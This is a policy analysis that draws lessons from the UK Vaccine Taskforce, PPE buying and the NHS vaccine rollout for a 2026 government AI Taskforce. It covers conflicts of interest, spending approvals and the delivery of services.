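Even with the Prime Minister's support, a taskforce can put off the officials it depends on. Hannah Keenan of the Institute for Government explained how in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* (September 2026). She was writing about three other Burnham taskforces, on the cost of living, public control and community renewal, all of which Haigh chairs. She did not discuss the AI Taskforce, but it faces many of the same conditions.

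Keenan describes a taskforce as usually a group of officials at the centre, under a senior minister, with limited time to coordinate work that belongs to no single department. A taskforce does not necessarily have formal powers. She reports that many officials, especially at the centre, are tired of taskforces. One reason is that a new taskforce duplicates work, adding its own processes to coordination that other people are already doing. The other is that it disempowers officials who have worked on a problem for years, by treating their work as mere input to its own or by ignoring it and starting again.

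The AI Taskforce clearly risks duplicating other work in government. Three weeks before its launch, the Cabinet Office was advertising for an AI innovation director, at up to £163,000 a year, to work on "championing, coordinating and tracking" AI adoption across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). The Cabinet Office then gave the taskforce a very similar task. The new director could work for the taskforce, but unless somebody arranges that, departments will get two sets of requests for the same information.

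The Government Digital Service is a bigger problem, because its staff know a great deal about putting software into public services and it now belongs to the culture department. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* quotes Angela Hilton, a former product lead at the service, who could see "no common ground" between it and its new department. Hilton wrote that its staff had belonged to three departments in three years, and that each move takes time, costs money and harms delivery. The taskforce therefore needs help from people who may still be settling into the culture department.

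Keenan thinks Haigh's taskforces have the right foundations. They sit at the centre of government under a powerful minister, they are clearly priorities for Burnham, their subjects cut across departments, and they began while policy was still taking shape. Earlier research by the Institute found that a unit needs all of these to succeed.

The AI Taskforce is at the centre, and its subject cuts across departments, but it is weaker on the other conditions. Narayan attends Cabinet but is much less senior than Haigh. AI was not among the three priorities that Burnham set in September, although his decision to chair the new committee suggests that it has since become a higher priority. The taskforce also joined a policy already under way, with departments running trial projects since 2025, so its staff have more existing work to fit around.

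Keenan also lists what Haigh should do next. Each taskforce should have a small core team and borrow help from officials at the centre who already work on related issues, without taking over or duplicating their jobs. It should share power with people outside the centre, including councils and mayors. Its leader should keep asking how people working alongside the taskforce experience it, but it would be better for Haigh to appoint someone who is part insider and part outsider to do this for all three taskforces. Vallance might suit that role in the AI Taskforce, since he knows Whitehall well and is outside the unit's chain of command.

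Keenan accepts that working this way means giving up some control and making responsibilities less clear. The Cabinet Office took a different lesson from the Vaccine Taskforce, that an "empowered unit" gets results. Letting a few people decide worked for buying vaccines because the people negotiating the contracts could do most of the work themselves. MacNamara's complaint about the Covid-19 Taskforce, that a small group missed the arguments other departments would have made, is a better guide to AI adoption. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions are more likely than the Cabinet Office to know why a letter-summarising tool would fail in a job centre, and the taskforce needs to hear from them before it asks a committee to impose one.

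## Experts from industry and their conflicts of interest

Few job centre staff could tell whether the maker of a letter-summarising tool was exaggerating what it can do. The Vaccine Taskforce had the same difficulty with drug companies, so it recruited people who had spent their careers in the industry. These recruits could judge the companies because they were close to them, but that closeness also gave some of them conflicts of interest.

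### The people in the Vaccine Taskforce

Bingham trained as a biochemist and then went into venture capital. In 2020 she was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, which builds and funds biotechnology companies, and she still held that post when she gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). She chaired the taskforce unpaid. Dix, her deputy, had been a research director at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and then led several smaller drug companies, two of them with Bingham's backing. C4X Discovery, the company he chaired, lent him to the taskforce and charged for three days a week, although he worked full time.

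Dix says the civil service had no industrial or vaccine research expertise when he started, so he found people through his own contacts. Giovanni Della Cioppa had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK. Ian McCubbin knew drug manufacturing. Divya Chadha Manek came from the National Institute for Health Research, where she worked with companies that ran trials in the UK. Some specialists began work the day Dix approached them and waited weeks for a contract.

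Elliott built the civil service side. Ruth Todd, who had worked with him at the Ministry of Defence, managed the projects and protected the unit against hackers. Madelaine McTernan, from the body that manages the government's stakes in companies, negotiated the contracts. The unit kept this mixture as it grew. By September 2021 its 270 staff were civil servants, secondees from industry and contractors, according to the UK government's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group*.

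In her Romanes lecture at Oxford, *From Wartime to Peacetime*, Bingham (2021) said that the outside experts gave advice, while civil servants negotiated and handled day-to-day spending. "Ministers, and only ministers" decided what to buy. This kept people with business interests from controlling public money. But Bingham also said that very few people in government knew enough to challenge her team's work. Ministers therefore could not easily tell whether a recommendation was bad.

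Full-time experts seem to have made more difference than the part-time board Vallance had assembled earlier, which met by video call every two weeks. One member of the expert advisory group told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the early taskforce had risked becoming a talking shop, and that it lacked a clear mission until Bingham and Dix joined.

### What their knowledge changed

The Imperial College vaccine allows a rough comparison between specialists and ordinary consultants. After Dix's team advised against funding it, Todd's office hired a consultancy, Newton, to check the team's work. According to Dix, the consultants had little expertise in life sciences and took another six months to reach the same conclusion. Dix is not a neutral judge of consultants hired to check his team. A second opinion on a large public investment was also a sensible precaution, but six months was nearly as long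 as Bingham's whole term as chair.

Knowledge of the industry also helped with negotiations. Dix's team worked out what each company could deliver and what help it needed, and McTernan then put the terms into a contract. McCubbin's manufacturing plan covered more than the vaccines, and the taskforce checked that the country had enough vials, stoppers and even sand to make the glass. A buyer new to the industry might have secured the vaccine without making sure there were enough vials to hold it.

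The government did not always follow the experts' advice. They recommended buying Evusheld, an antibody treatment, for about half a million people whose immune systems were too weak for vaccines to protect them well. Chris Whitty and the health department refused because, as Dix understood it, they thought it was poor value for money. Dix still thinks they were wrong, because those people had to keep isolating. But his expertise was in whether the treatment would work, and the health department had to weigh it against everything else the NHS could buy.

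Bingham and Dix were angriest about Valneva, whose contract the government cancelled in September 2021, after both had left. A minister told Parliament that the regulator would not approve the vaccine. The main trial was weeks from producing results, and Dix says no data supported the claim. The results were good, and the government had to correct the statement. Bingham accepted that the UK may already have had enough vaccine, which is a reasonable ground for cancelling. She objected to the government accusing Valneva of breaching the contract, apparently to avoid paying costs it had asked the company to take on. Both had helped to make the deal and had reason to defend it, but the mistaken prediction about approval is documented.

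### The objections to Bingham's appointment

The government did not advertise Bingham's job. She understood that officials had considered a list of names and that Johnson largely made the choice himself. She had been at university with him, and her mother's first cousin is married to his sister. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Conservative MP and a Treasury minister. She told the Covid-19 Inquiry that she and Johnson were not very close and that she had never been political.

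She also had a business connection with Vallance, whom she consulted before accepting. They had known each other since 2006. While he worked at GSK, he supported two companies that her firm created from the drug maker's abandoned neuroscience projects. He later sat on the scientific advisory board of a dementia fund that her firm manages.

These links do not show that Johnson chose badly. Experienced biotechnology investors in Britain tend to know one another, and the taskforce needed someone the companies already trusted. The emergency is a better defence of the appointment, because the government filled the job in 11 days and an open competition would have taken longer. But the emergency justifies only a short appointment, and hers lasted about seven months.

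Her financial interests got more scrutiny than the decision to appoint her. An official at the health department examined her company roles and the funds of her firm, SV Health Investors, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. She left two boards and kept her declaration of interests up to date. The firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid vaccine companies while she was chair. A stock-market trust it managed also stopped buying and selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left.

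Because the trust could neither buy nor sell vaccine shares, it could not profit by trading on what Bingham learned in government. Some interest remained, since any vaccine shares the trust already held could still rise in value. The restriction also prevented the trust from adjusting its holdings to keep in line with the Nasdaq biotechnology index, of which vaccine companies made up a substantial part.

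As far as Bingham knew, everyone in the taskforce went through the same checks and nobody was involved with a Covid vaccine company. But Dix's company, C4X, had made a deal with Sanofi in an area unrelated to vaccines. Although he had declared the deal, an official made him leave a discussion of the Sanofi vaccine, which he had assessed himself. Dix saw this as part of a wider suspicion of people from industry. The official was right, though, because C4X had a commercial relationship with the seller.

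The advisory board that Vallance chaired had closer ties to the Oxford and Imperial vaccines, which it had helped choose for funding. Its members included John Bell of Oxford, the senior AstraZeneca executive Mene Pangalos, and Robin Shattock, who led the work on Imperial's vaccine. Dix does not describe how the board handled these members' interests, but his team's later checks gave some protection because the team was willing to reject one of the two vaccines.

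In November 2020 the *Sunday Times* reported that the taskforce had spent £670,000 on public relations consultants. The business department replied that it had hired them for a limited time under normal public-sector rules. Bingham did need some specialist help, because the taskforce had to recruit trial volunteers and one of its seven goals was to explain vaccine development to Parliament and commentators. In her lecture she complained that the department already had 120 communications staff and that she could not see what they all achieved. That complaint is fair, but it also raises the question of why none of those staff could have done the consultants' work.

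Newspapers also criticised Bingham for a talk she gave that October to an American conference of private equity investors. The government said officials had approved the talk and that it relied on public information. The UK Vaccine Taskforce's slides, later published with parts blacked out, cite Airfinity, a commercial data company, as the source of their overview of the world's vaccines. Investors could have bought that information, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the rest.

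Official verdicts on the taskforce have been favourable, but they mostly concern its results. Hallett praised its "excellent work", and *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* credited the speed and quality of its analysis and its commercial approach to deals. The review addressed five questions about what the unit achieved and why, none of which concerned how Johnson picked its chair. Good results do not show whether the appointment process was fair, since an open competition might have produced the same chair or an equally good one.

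### Whose expertise the AI Taskforce has

According to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*, Vallance was still a minister on 22 July 2026, two days before the government announced him as chair. That left no time for an open competition, and unlike during the pandemic, there was no emergency to excuse skipping one.

He was a hospital consultant and a professor of medicine before he joined GSK. Some of his research used large databases of electronic health records, according to the Centre for Science and Policy, so he knows the kind of data that many NHS tools would depend on. The Centre lists no job at an AI company among his posts. That limits his inside knowledge of the suppliers, but also means he has no former AI employer to favour.

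Ilott has spent most of his career in or around government. He was a researcher at the Institute for Government and worked on Brexit as a civil servant before his time on the Covid-19 Taskforce. Leading AISI prepared him well to question AI companies' safety claims, but less well to judge whether a product will save a hospital time.

Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the government, where she helped to build AISI's technical research. She became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in August 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The Cabinet Office said she gave up that post and her full-time one at AISI for personal reasons. She now advises the AI Taskforce on security and has a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The taskforce has kept her advice but lost a full-time expert with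 experience inside a leading AI company. Her new title covers security rather than the choice of products for public services.

By 6 December 2026, more than four months after the launch, the government had not announced any industry members or secondees for the AI Taskforce, or a new prime ministerial adviser. It may have recruited people without announcing them. Bingham's team was largely in place within six weeks. Even the 2023 AI taskforce had a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as its chair.

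Other parts of government have some of the missing experience. Kalbir Sohi, the government's first chief AI officer, was hired to run the AI teams at the Government Digital Service. He previously worked at Facebook, Spotify and HM Revenue & Customs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer*. Borrowing people like him would be quicker than recruiting from companies and would create fewer conflicts of interest.

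The AI Taskforce has Ilott in the role Elliott held in 2020, but it has not announced anyone for Dix's role. It probably has fewer conflicts of interest as a result. But a team that cannot assess a supplier's product for itself has to rely on the supplier's own figures or hire consultants, and the Imperial case shows how slow consultants can be.

### Why conflicts over AI are harder to manage

The vaccine companies wanted to sell the government a product, and a regulator independent of the taskforce would decide whether anyone could use it. If Bingham or a colleague had favoured a friend's company, the country could have lost money and time, but the vaccine would still have had to pass its trials.

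No UK regulator has to approve a general-purpose AI model before a department buys it. Some medical software needs approval, but a tool that summarises letters in a job centre generally does not. AISI tests advanced models for dangers, not for whether a tool does its job well. The buyer's judgement, and any bias in it, therefore matters more than it did with vaccines.

AI companies also deal with the government in several ways at once. Suppose a company is bidding to supply job centres, considering where to build a data centre, and offering to lend the AI Taskforce some engineers. AISI, in the same central office, is testing the company's newest model and finds a serious weakness. An official who wants the data centre built in Britain has a reason to play down the finding, even if they own no shares in the company and don't plan to work there.

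This kind of conflict comes from the official's duties, so declarations of interest do not catch it. An earlier government post, the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, openly combined such duties. The adviser was to help the UK's AI sector grow, support the use of AI across the economy and act as an ambassador to leading AI companies, according to a UK government press release. The AI Taskforce also has to promote growth and adoption. The Vaccine Taskforce had a milder version of the problem, since it wanted to build up British manufacturing while choosing vaccines.

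### Which safeguards from 2020 would transfer

The checks on Bingham before she started would work just as well for the AI taskforce. Officials outside the taskforce could examine each recruit's shares, company roles and promised jobs, and require them to leave any board that creates a conflict. Publishing recruits' declarations of interests would let MPs and rival suppliers check them too.

Restrictions on investments would be harder to copy. Bingham's firm could stay out of Covid vaccines because they were a small part of its business. A technology investor could not avoid AI as easily, because most technology companies now sell or depend on it. Researchers who have left an AI company may still own shares in it. The taskforce could require them to sell those shares, but some of the best candidates would then refuse the job.

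Leaving the room, as Dix did, works when an expert has a link to one seller among many. The taskforce examined about a dozen vaccines in detail, so Dix could miss a discussion of one and still be useful. But many AI products run on models from the same few companies. An adviser with shares in one of those companies might have to miss half the meetings, including those about other firms' products that run on its models.

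Outside experts should still only advise, while officials negotiate and somebody accountable takes the final decision. In 2020 a panel of ministers approved vaccine spending above £150 million. Few AI contracts for a single hospital or council will approach that amount, so a local manager with less time and technical help than a minister will usually take the final decision. The AI Taskforce could give those managers its experts' assessments and a note of each expert's interests.

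The regulator is the safeguard the AI Taskforce most lacks. For products that no regulator checks, the taskforce could appoint someone with no stake in the sale to measure the results of each pilot. That rules out the supplier and should also rule out the taskforce's own staff, because their success depends on getting AI into use.

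## Fast money, approvals and contracts

A department that has tested a product and wants to buy it still needs permission to spend the money. The British government keeps this process slow so that officials don't waste money or favour their friends. In 2020 it relaxed the rules for vaccines, and later governments treated the result as a model. It also relaxed them for masks, gowns and gloves in the same months, and wasted almost £10 billion.

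### How the government normally approves spending

Officials begin by writing a business case, which explains why they need the money, what it should achieve and how they will manage it. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Vaccine Taskforce's business cases often ran to more than 100 pages. The standard template covered strategic, economic, commercial and management arguments but had no section on the science, which she considered vital to any decision about an untested vaccine.

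The department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for its spending, then decides whether the plan is lawful, proper, practical and good value. A department can approve spending up to a fixed limit, but above that it needs the Treasury's consent. The Cabinet Office sets a separate limit for commercial purchases.

Normally the department also has to let suppliers compete for the contract. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on buying medical equipment, puts the minimum time for an open competition at 40 to 65 days. A department can skip the competition and make a "direct award" only in certain circumstances, such as an extreme emergency. Direct awards made up an estimated 7% of UK public contracts in 2019. The department still had to publish the main details of a direct award within 30 days.

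### A shorter route for vaccines

The Vaccine Taskforce kept most of these steps but got through them faster. It still had to write a full business case for each investment, which the accounting officer still had to assess. But the Treasury raised the business department's limit from £70 million to £150 million per investment, according to the National Audit Office, and the Cabinet Office raised its limit from £10 million to £50 million. The department's investment committee usually took four weeks to make a decision, but it decided on the taskforce's proposals in seven to nine days.

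Anything above £150 million then went to a new Ministerial Panel. Its members were Sharma, Hancock, Steve Barclay (chief secretary to the Treasury) and Lord Agnew (a Cabinet Office minister). The taskforce could therefore get an answer from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office at a single meeting, often at short notice. Bingham, who compared the panel to an investment firm's committee, attended with Elliott and McTernan to answer questions. By 8 December 2020 the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

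In June 2020 the taskforce asked for an overall budget of up to £5.2 billion, a figure that Bingham said involved a good deal of guesswork. The business department estimated the economic benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion, so even the lowest estimate was about twice the amount requested.

The National Audit Office and Bingham both say that the Treasury approved this budget in September, while *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* gives July. If September is right, the government signed its first vaccine contract, with AstraZeneca on 28 August, before the Treasury had approved the whole programme. Bingham thought the Treasury was too slow, but said the delay did no harm because her team already had permission to negotiate. The Treasury later let the department move money between projects as its needs changed. For example, the department had set money aside for early manufacturing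 at Oxford. When its contract with AstraZeneca came to cover more of those costs, the department could spend some of the Oxford money on other things, including vaccine contracts.

The taskforce negotiated with each developer separately instead of holding a competition. Competitions work best when several companies can supply much the same thing, but each developer had a different vaccine, and any one of them might have been the only success.

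The companies also wanted indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of legal claims against them. Many asked for protection against every claim over side effects, but ministers agreed to cover only a range of specific circumstances, usually without a cap. Ventilator makers received similar protection that year, on the grounds that they were working much faster than usual. Indemnities are easy to grant in a hurry because the government pays nothing when it signs them, but nobody can know what they will eventually cost.

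Bingham wanted less supervision than she got. The Cabinet Office asked for progress spreadsheets twice a week, and in July 2020, before the taskforce had signed any contracts, the National Audit Office decided to investigate it. She objected, and the auditors delayed their start by a month, but she still thought the investigation distracted her team at a crucial time. Her complaint about the timing is understandable, but the auditors gave Parliament an independent account of the advance payments and indemnities while the taskforce was still making deals.

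### The Pfizer-BioNTech contract

Bingham began work on the Pfizer-BioNTech deal in May 2020 by contacting Sean Marett, a BioNTech executive she had backed at an earlier company. Dix's team then examined the vaccine, found both companies open with their information, and concluded that they could win approval and produce enough doses quickly.

By July the taskforce had agreed outline terms on price, delivery dates and quantity, though these were not yet legally binding. The UK would buy 40 million doses, the most the companies could guarantee. Bingham recalls a commitment of more than $800 million, or more than $20 a dose.

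Pfizer and BioNTech then each called to warn that the Trump administration was planning to use the Defense Production Act to requisition all the available vaccine. To secure its doses, the UK had to agree binding wording on the indemnity within 24 hours.

Elliott and McTernan got the decision within 24 hours, which was possible because officials had spent the previous few weeks estimating what claims might cost. Bingham had also already told Johnson and Sharma that they would have to be ready to sign an indemnity. The government dates the deal to 20 July, and the two sides signed the full contract in October. The whole process took about five months, most of it spent on checks and negotiation.

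### Protective equipment and the High Priority Lane

The officials buying personal protective equipment (PPE) had no such preparation. In March 2020 hospitals were running short, and governments around the world were competing for the same stock while prices rose daily or even hourly. The health department set up a buying operation called the PPE Cell, which grew to about 500 people and signed about 400 contracts, all of them direct awards.

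The Treasury tried to keep some control. Officials were supposed to avoid paying more than 25% above the recent average price, and an accounting officer had to examine every purchase. Only three people did this job. They considered an average of four offers a day, and sometimes up to 11, each with up to a dozen complicated documents. They could not apply the price rule consistently because the price data did not reliably match the type of equipment offered. Officials generally had to finish their checks on a supplier within 24 to 48 hours, and from April they had four hours for promising offers.

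More than 15,000 suppliers came forward. Some people with contacts in government went straight to ministers, MPs or senior officials, who passed on the offers and then often chased the buying team for updates. In March officials created a separate mailbox for these offers. It became the High Priority Lane, also known as the VIP Lane, and ran until May. Suppliers in the lane got a dedicated caseworker, faster replies and more help with incomplete offers. The later technical and financial checks were the same for everyone.

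In the High Priority Lane, 54 of 430 suppliers (13%) won contracts, compared with 160 of 15,194 (1%) outside it. Officials who worked on the lane told the Inquiry that its offers were better. If they were, a higher success rate would be expected, so the gap does not prove favouritism by itself.

But the health department's own data do little to support that explanation. Only 11% of the lane's contracts were directly with manufacturers, compared with 28% of the others. The lane's average prices were higher for every type of equipment, and more of its contracts ran into problems. The price comparison is rough, because it ignores differences in quality and date of purchase.

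Hallett describes one supplier, Meller Designs, a fashion company whose owner was a friend of Michael Gove. Officials wrote that the owner had "Michael Gove's ear", and the company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence and that ministers did not award contracts. Hallett found no evidence of cronyism or corruption in the final decisions on any contract, but she found that suppliers in the lane received favourable treatment. The High Court had ruled in 2022 that the lane was unlawful because it did not treat offers equally.

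Her published findings leave out the prominent case of a company called PPE Medpro. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) explains that the chapter on the company could not appear with the rest of the report in July. The Inquiry withheld it to protect a criminal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*. PPE Medpro won contracts worth more than £200 million after a referral through the lane. Michelle Mone, a Conservative politician linked to the company, and her husband, Douglas Barrowman, deny wrongdoing.

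The High Priority Lane was the biggest scandal, but it cannot explain most of the losses. The UK government and the devolved administrations spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The health department spent £4.2 billion through the lane, so even if all of that was wasted, more than half the loss came from other purchases. Hallett puts much of the blame on poor planning and information. Buyers could not easily find out how much equipment hospitals had or how quickly they were using it.

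Secrecy worsened the damage to public trust. The department missed the 30-day publication deadline for 94% of its direct awards for protective equipment up to early October 2020. Hallett thought the delays were understandable at the start of the crisis but harder to excuse later.

### Why the vaccine purchases went better

Both groups of officials spent quickly, took risks with public money and awarded contracts without the usual competition. The table shows the main differences in how they worked.

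| | Vaccines | Protective equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | About 190 candidate vaccines | More than 15,000 suppliers |
| Contracts | Five by 8 December 2020 | About 400 |
| Checks before signing | Specialists examined 12 candidates in detail | Usually 24 to 48 hours for each supplier |
| Final approval | Four ministers meeting together | One of three accounting officers |
| Check on quality | Regulator had to approve each vaccine before use | Officials generally checked goods after they arrived |

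The number of decisions probably mattered most. Four ministers can look closely at five contracts in six meetings, but an accounting officer cannot do the same with 11 offers in a day. Barclay and Agnew, who both sat on the vaccine panel, also had to approve other pandemic spending. Barclay told the Inquiry that he was "deeply uncomfortable" about approving huge sums for equipment with so little time. In July 2020 Agnew asked why he had less than a day to approve more than £1 billion for testing laboratories. On the vaccine panel, the same two ministers had fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

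Expertise mattered too. Moderna took its offer directly to ministers, much as suppliers in the High Priority Lane did, but Dix's specialists could examine the offer and advise against it. By contrast, Andy Wood, who led the team buying personal protective equipment (PPE), said he had "no expertise in PPE".

The comparison is a little unfair to Wood's team. Nurses needed gowns that week, whereas nobody could deliver an approved vaccine in the summer of 2020, so Bingham could spend two months on the terms of a deal. The taskforce also bought far more doses than the country used, but it had planned for some of its purchases to fail, whereas the health department never intended to buy unusable equipment.

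Hallett was less critical of the Ventilator Challenge, a programme to design and build ventilators in Britain, and concluded that its process suited the purpose. The programme also had loose spending controls, and the government wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it did not use. But ministers had accepted from the start that some designs would fail, and commercial specialists worked inside the projects.

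For future emergencies, Hallett wants officials to judge every offer of healthcare equipment by the same objective criteria, with no high priority lane. She also wants health departments to agree with their treasuries in advance how they will approve urgent spending. In 2020 they had to argue about this during the emergency, and that winter the Treasury refused retrospective approval for £13 billion of spending on protective equipment.

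### Darren Jones's taskforces

In early 2026, when Keir Starmer was Prime Minister, his chief secretary, Darren Jones, proposed allowing similar exemptions outside emergencies. He announced taskforces that would hire more flexibly, buy more quickly and skip some approvals, with a direct line to No. 10. He had not yet chosen their subjects, and said ministers would compete to get one for their top priority. He cited the Vaccine Taskforce and the recovery of the passport office as examples of success.

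Keenan, in *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, replied that these examples hold different lessons. The Vaccine Taskforce depended on outside experts and a willingness to take big risks. Abi Tierney, who received much of the credit for the passport office's recovery, worked through the details of an existing system to fix what had gone wrong. Keenan also pointed out that the government bought protective equipment outside the normal rules, with an appetite for risk similar to the Vaccine Taskforce's.

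Her broader objection was that exemptions leave the normal system unchanged. If a special team needs exemptions to get anything done, she argued, the government should change the rules. She supported taskforces for a small number of well-defined problems, alongside wider reform, but worried that they would take up the ministerial time that reform needs.

The business department's history supports her. It shortened its investment decisions for Brexit projects before the pandemic and for vaccines in 2020, but both times it sped up only selected projects. Darren Jones could answer that a taskforce is a good place to find out which approvals are unnecessary, but that works only if somebody then removes them for everyone else. Keenan did welcome Jones's separate plan to reduce approvals across the civil service, which drew on a trial at the tax authority.

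### What the AI Taskforce has

Burnham's AI Taskforce has a direct line to the Prime Minister through its chair, but as of 5 December 2026 the government does not appear to have published a budget or separate spending limit for it, or any exemption from the usual rules on hiring and buying. Nor does the government appear to have said whether the taskforce will get the freedoms that Darren Jones described.

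The taskforce may have private arrangements with the Treasury, and it must have some money to pay its staff, but Parliament and suppliers cannot judge powers they have not seen. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in 2023. The armed forces also have an AI taskforce, Taskforce RAID, which works on problems such as processing intelligence quickly. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says that this unit is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, so such powers need not be secret, even in defence.

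The 2026 Budget included new money for AI, which the Prime Minister's Office described on 30 November as another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement did not include details of how the government would divide the £500 million, over how many years it would spend it, or who would control it. AISI already tests frontier models, so it is an obvious candidate for part of the money. But it would be a mistake to count the £500 million as the taskforce's budget, because all three purposes concern safety and security rather than the everyday use of AI in public services, which the taskforce is supposed to lead.

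If Burnham gives the taskforce special powers, the experience of 2020 suggests he should choose them carefully. Buying AI for public services could involve hundreds of contracts with hospitals, councils and departments, and many companies will ask ministers for help in winning them. In that respect it looks more like buying protective equipment than buying vaccines. There is no emergency to justify skipping competition, and 40 to 65 days is a short delay in a programme that will last for years. AI companies that already sell their products also have a weaker case for indemnities than vaccine makers did.

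The power to move money between projects would be more useful. Suppose the taskforce is paying for four trials of software that drafts hospital letters, and one goes badly. If the taskforce needs a new business case to spend the remaining money elsewhere, it may be tempted to let the bad trial continue. The Treasury could instead approve one budget for all four trials, with an agreed limit on the total loss, and let the taskforce shift money to the systems that work.

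## Giving vaccines and putting AI to use in public services

Emily Lawson, who led England's vaccination programme, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the Vaccine Taskforce was responsible for buying the vaccines and bringing them to Public Health England's stores. From there, each of the four UK nations ran its own programme. Like a vaccine in a warehouse, an AI tool that has done well in a trial does no good until people use it. The AI Taskforce may therefore have more to learn from the people who gave the vaccines than from those who bought them.

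### Emily Lawson's programme

Lawson had worked for the consultancy McKinsey and two large retailers before she joined NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, in 2017. In autumn 2020 she helped test its plans for giving a Covid vaccine, and found the team struggling with the complexity of the job and political pressure. She took her concerns to Simon Stevens, the chief executive, and about two weeks later he suggested that she lead the programme. *When government works* (Freedman, 2026) published her account, the first she had given to the media.

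Lawson started on 9 November, the week Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, and had a month before the first vaccination. Her colleagues had already planned for staff, sites and supplies, but the plans did not fit together, partly because nobody yet knew how they would be allowed to transport the vaccine. She used a mission statement to get people to act. Specialists could make difficult choices without asking her, as long as the result served the purpose they had all agreed.

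Lawson also cut down on meetings. In her first week she spent 24 hours reporting to other parts of government, including the Treasury, No. 10 and the Vaccine Taskforce. Everyone agreed there were too many meetings, but each thought their own was essential. Lawson accepted that each request was reasonable, but together they left little time to fix anything.

The Inquiry's lawyer asked Lawson why the NHS had led the rollout rather than a government department or a separate taskforce. She replied that the NHS has 1.3 million people who "deliver stuff every day", while few other parts of government run anything. The NHS already gave routine vaccinations and had relationships with local councils and community groups. It knew less about supply chains, so she asked the army for help, and it sent the logistics brigade that had worked with her on protective equipment.

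On 20 November Lawson wrote to hospitals and councils to explain what she would provide nationally and what they had to do themselves, according to NHS England's closing submissions to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Her team handled supplies, training and the booking system. Seven regional directors helped choose sites, because they knew, for example, that people in one part of Bristol would not cross a main road to reach a surgery. But no region could opt out of having vaccination centres.

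Lawson told Freedman that with so little time, she had to use existing systems wherever possible. That made it easier to justify building something new where the existing system plainly would not work.

### Priorities, sites and targets

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, a group of independent experts, decided who should be vaccinated first. Care home residents and their carers came first, followed by people over 80 and health and social care workers. After that, priority depended mainly on age and medical risk. Chris Whitty told the Inquiry that the order was a trade-off between choosing exactly the right people and keeping the system simple enough to work quickly. Imperial College London's *Implementation of covid-19 vaccination in the United Kingdom* calls the order fair overall, but notes criticism that it did not prioritise ethnic minority groups or workers such as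 teachers and bus drivers.

Lawson could not follow the list exactly at first. Until early December, the only places she knew could receive the Pfizer vaccine were hospitals with freezers at minus 70°C, and many care home residents could not travel to them. She planned to start mainly with health and care workers, who could get there. Then she learned that the December deliveries would not cover everyone over 80, and decided it would be wrong to vaccinate younger staff first. Days before the start, she told hospitals to work with GPs to invite the over-80s.

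Other types of site opened as her team solved the practical problems.

| First vaccinations | Type of site | What had to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2020 | Hospitals | Freezers at minus 70°C |
| 15 December 2020 | Groups of GP practices | Permission to move the vaccine at fridge temperature |
| 11 January 2021 | Mass vaccination centres | National booking system and a protocol for staff |
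| 14 January 2021 | Community pharmacies | Deliveries and storage that small sites could manage |
| 21 January 2021 | First mosque | A more stable vaccine in smaller packs |

England had 168 vaccination sites in mid-December and 1,293 by early February. Lawson wanted everyone to live within 10 miles of one. That target was too loose for cities, so in places with low uptake, such as parts of London and Leicester, she aimed to have a site within three bus stops.

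The new national booking system had to show which appointments each site could offer, which depended on the site's staff and its next delivery of vaccine. In late November Lawson's head of technology warned her that the system would not be ready for the launch. She held back the mass centres until January because she thought a system that crashed, or offered people appointments 100 miles away, would damage confidence in the vaccine. A witness for pharmacies told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that GPs often used a different booking system, so the new one never covered the whole programme.

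Lawson kept a chart of the doses she had planned for each week and the number staff gave. She said they generally met the plan but fell a little short in some weeks, when supplies varied. NHS England published its figures weekly at first and daily from 11 January. Hardman reported in *What lessons can be learnt from Britain's vaccine success?* that the government announced in April 2021 that it had offered a vaccine to everyone in the top nine priority groups three days ahead of schedule. The target worked well partly because vaccinations are easy to count and everyone knew from the trials that more of them would save more lives.

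### Who was left out

By July 2021 almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose, according to Hallett. The figure was about 90% in Scotland and Wales, and nearly 82% in Northern Ireland. By the end of June 2022, 83.7% of people over 12 in England had received two doses. Planners had originally assumed 75%, excluding children.

These averages hide large gaps between groups. *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out* (Tonkin, 2026) reports Hallett's finding that 96% of people aged 50 and over recorded as white British had received a dose by 27 June 2021. The rate was 15% lower among people of Pakistani or Chinese background, 20% lower among Black African people and 29% lower among Black Caribbean people, only about two-thirds of whom had received a dose. White British people over 80 were also less likely to have been vaccinated by early February 2021 if they lived in poorer areas.

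Many people who refused vaccination worried about safety and side effects. Hallett attributed some of this to false information online, but found that a lack of trust in authority was also a significant factor in the UK. Lawson said the NHS name reassured most people, but that some groups trusted no official body because of how they had been treated before.

Practical obstacles, as well as distrust, kept some people from getting vaccinated. Staff needed a patient's NHS number to check medical records, and this requirement put off or excluded some migrants. Lawson's team did not agree a safe alternative until the end of January 2021. That June, a temporary clinic in Soho advertised that nobody needed an NHS number, and 2,000 people came. Disability Rights UK (2026) and three other disability organisations highlighted Hallett's criticism that disabled people and their carers were confused about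 when they could get a vaccine.

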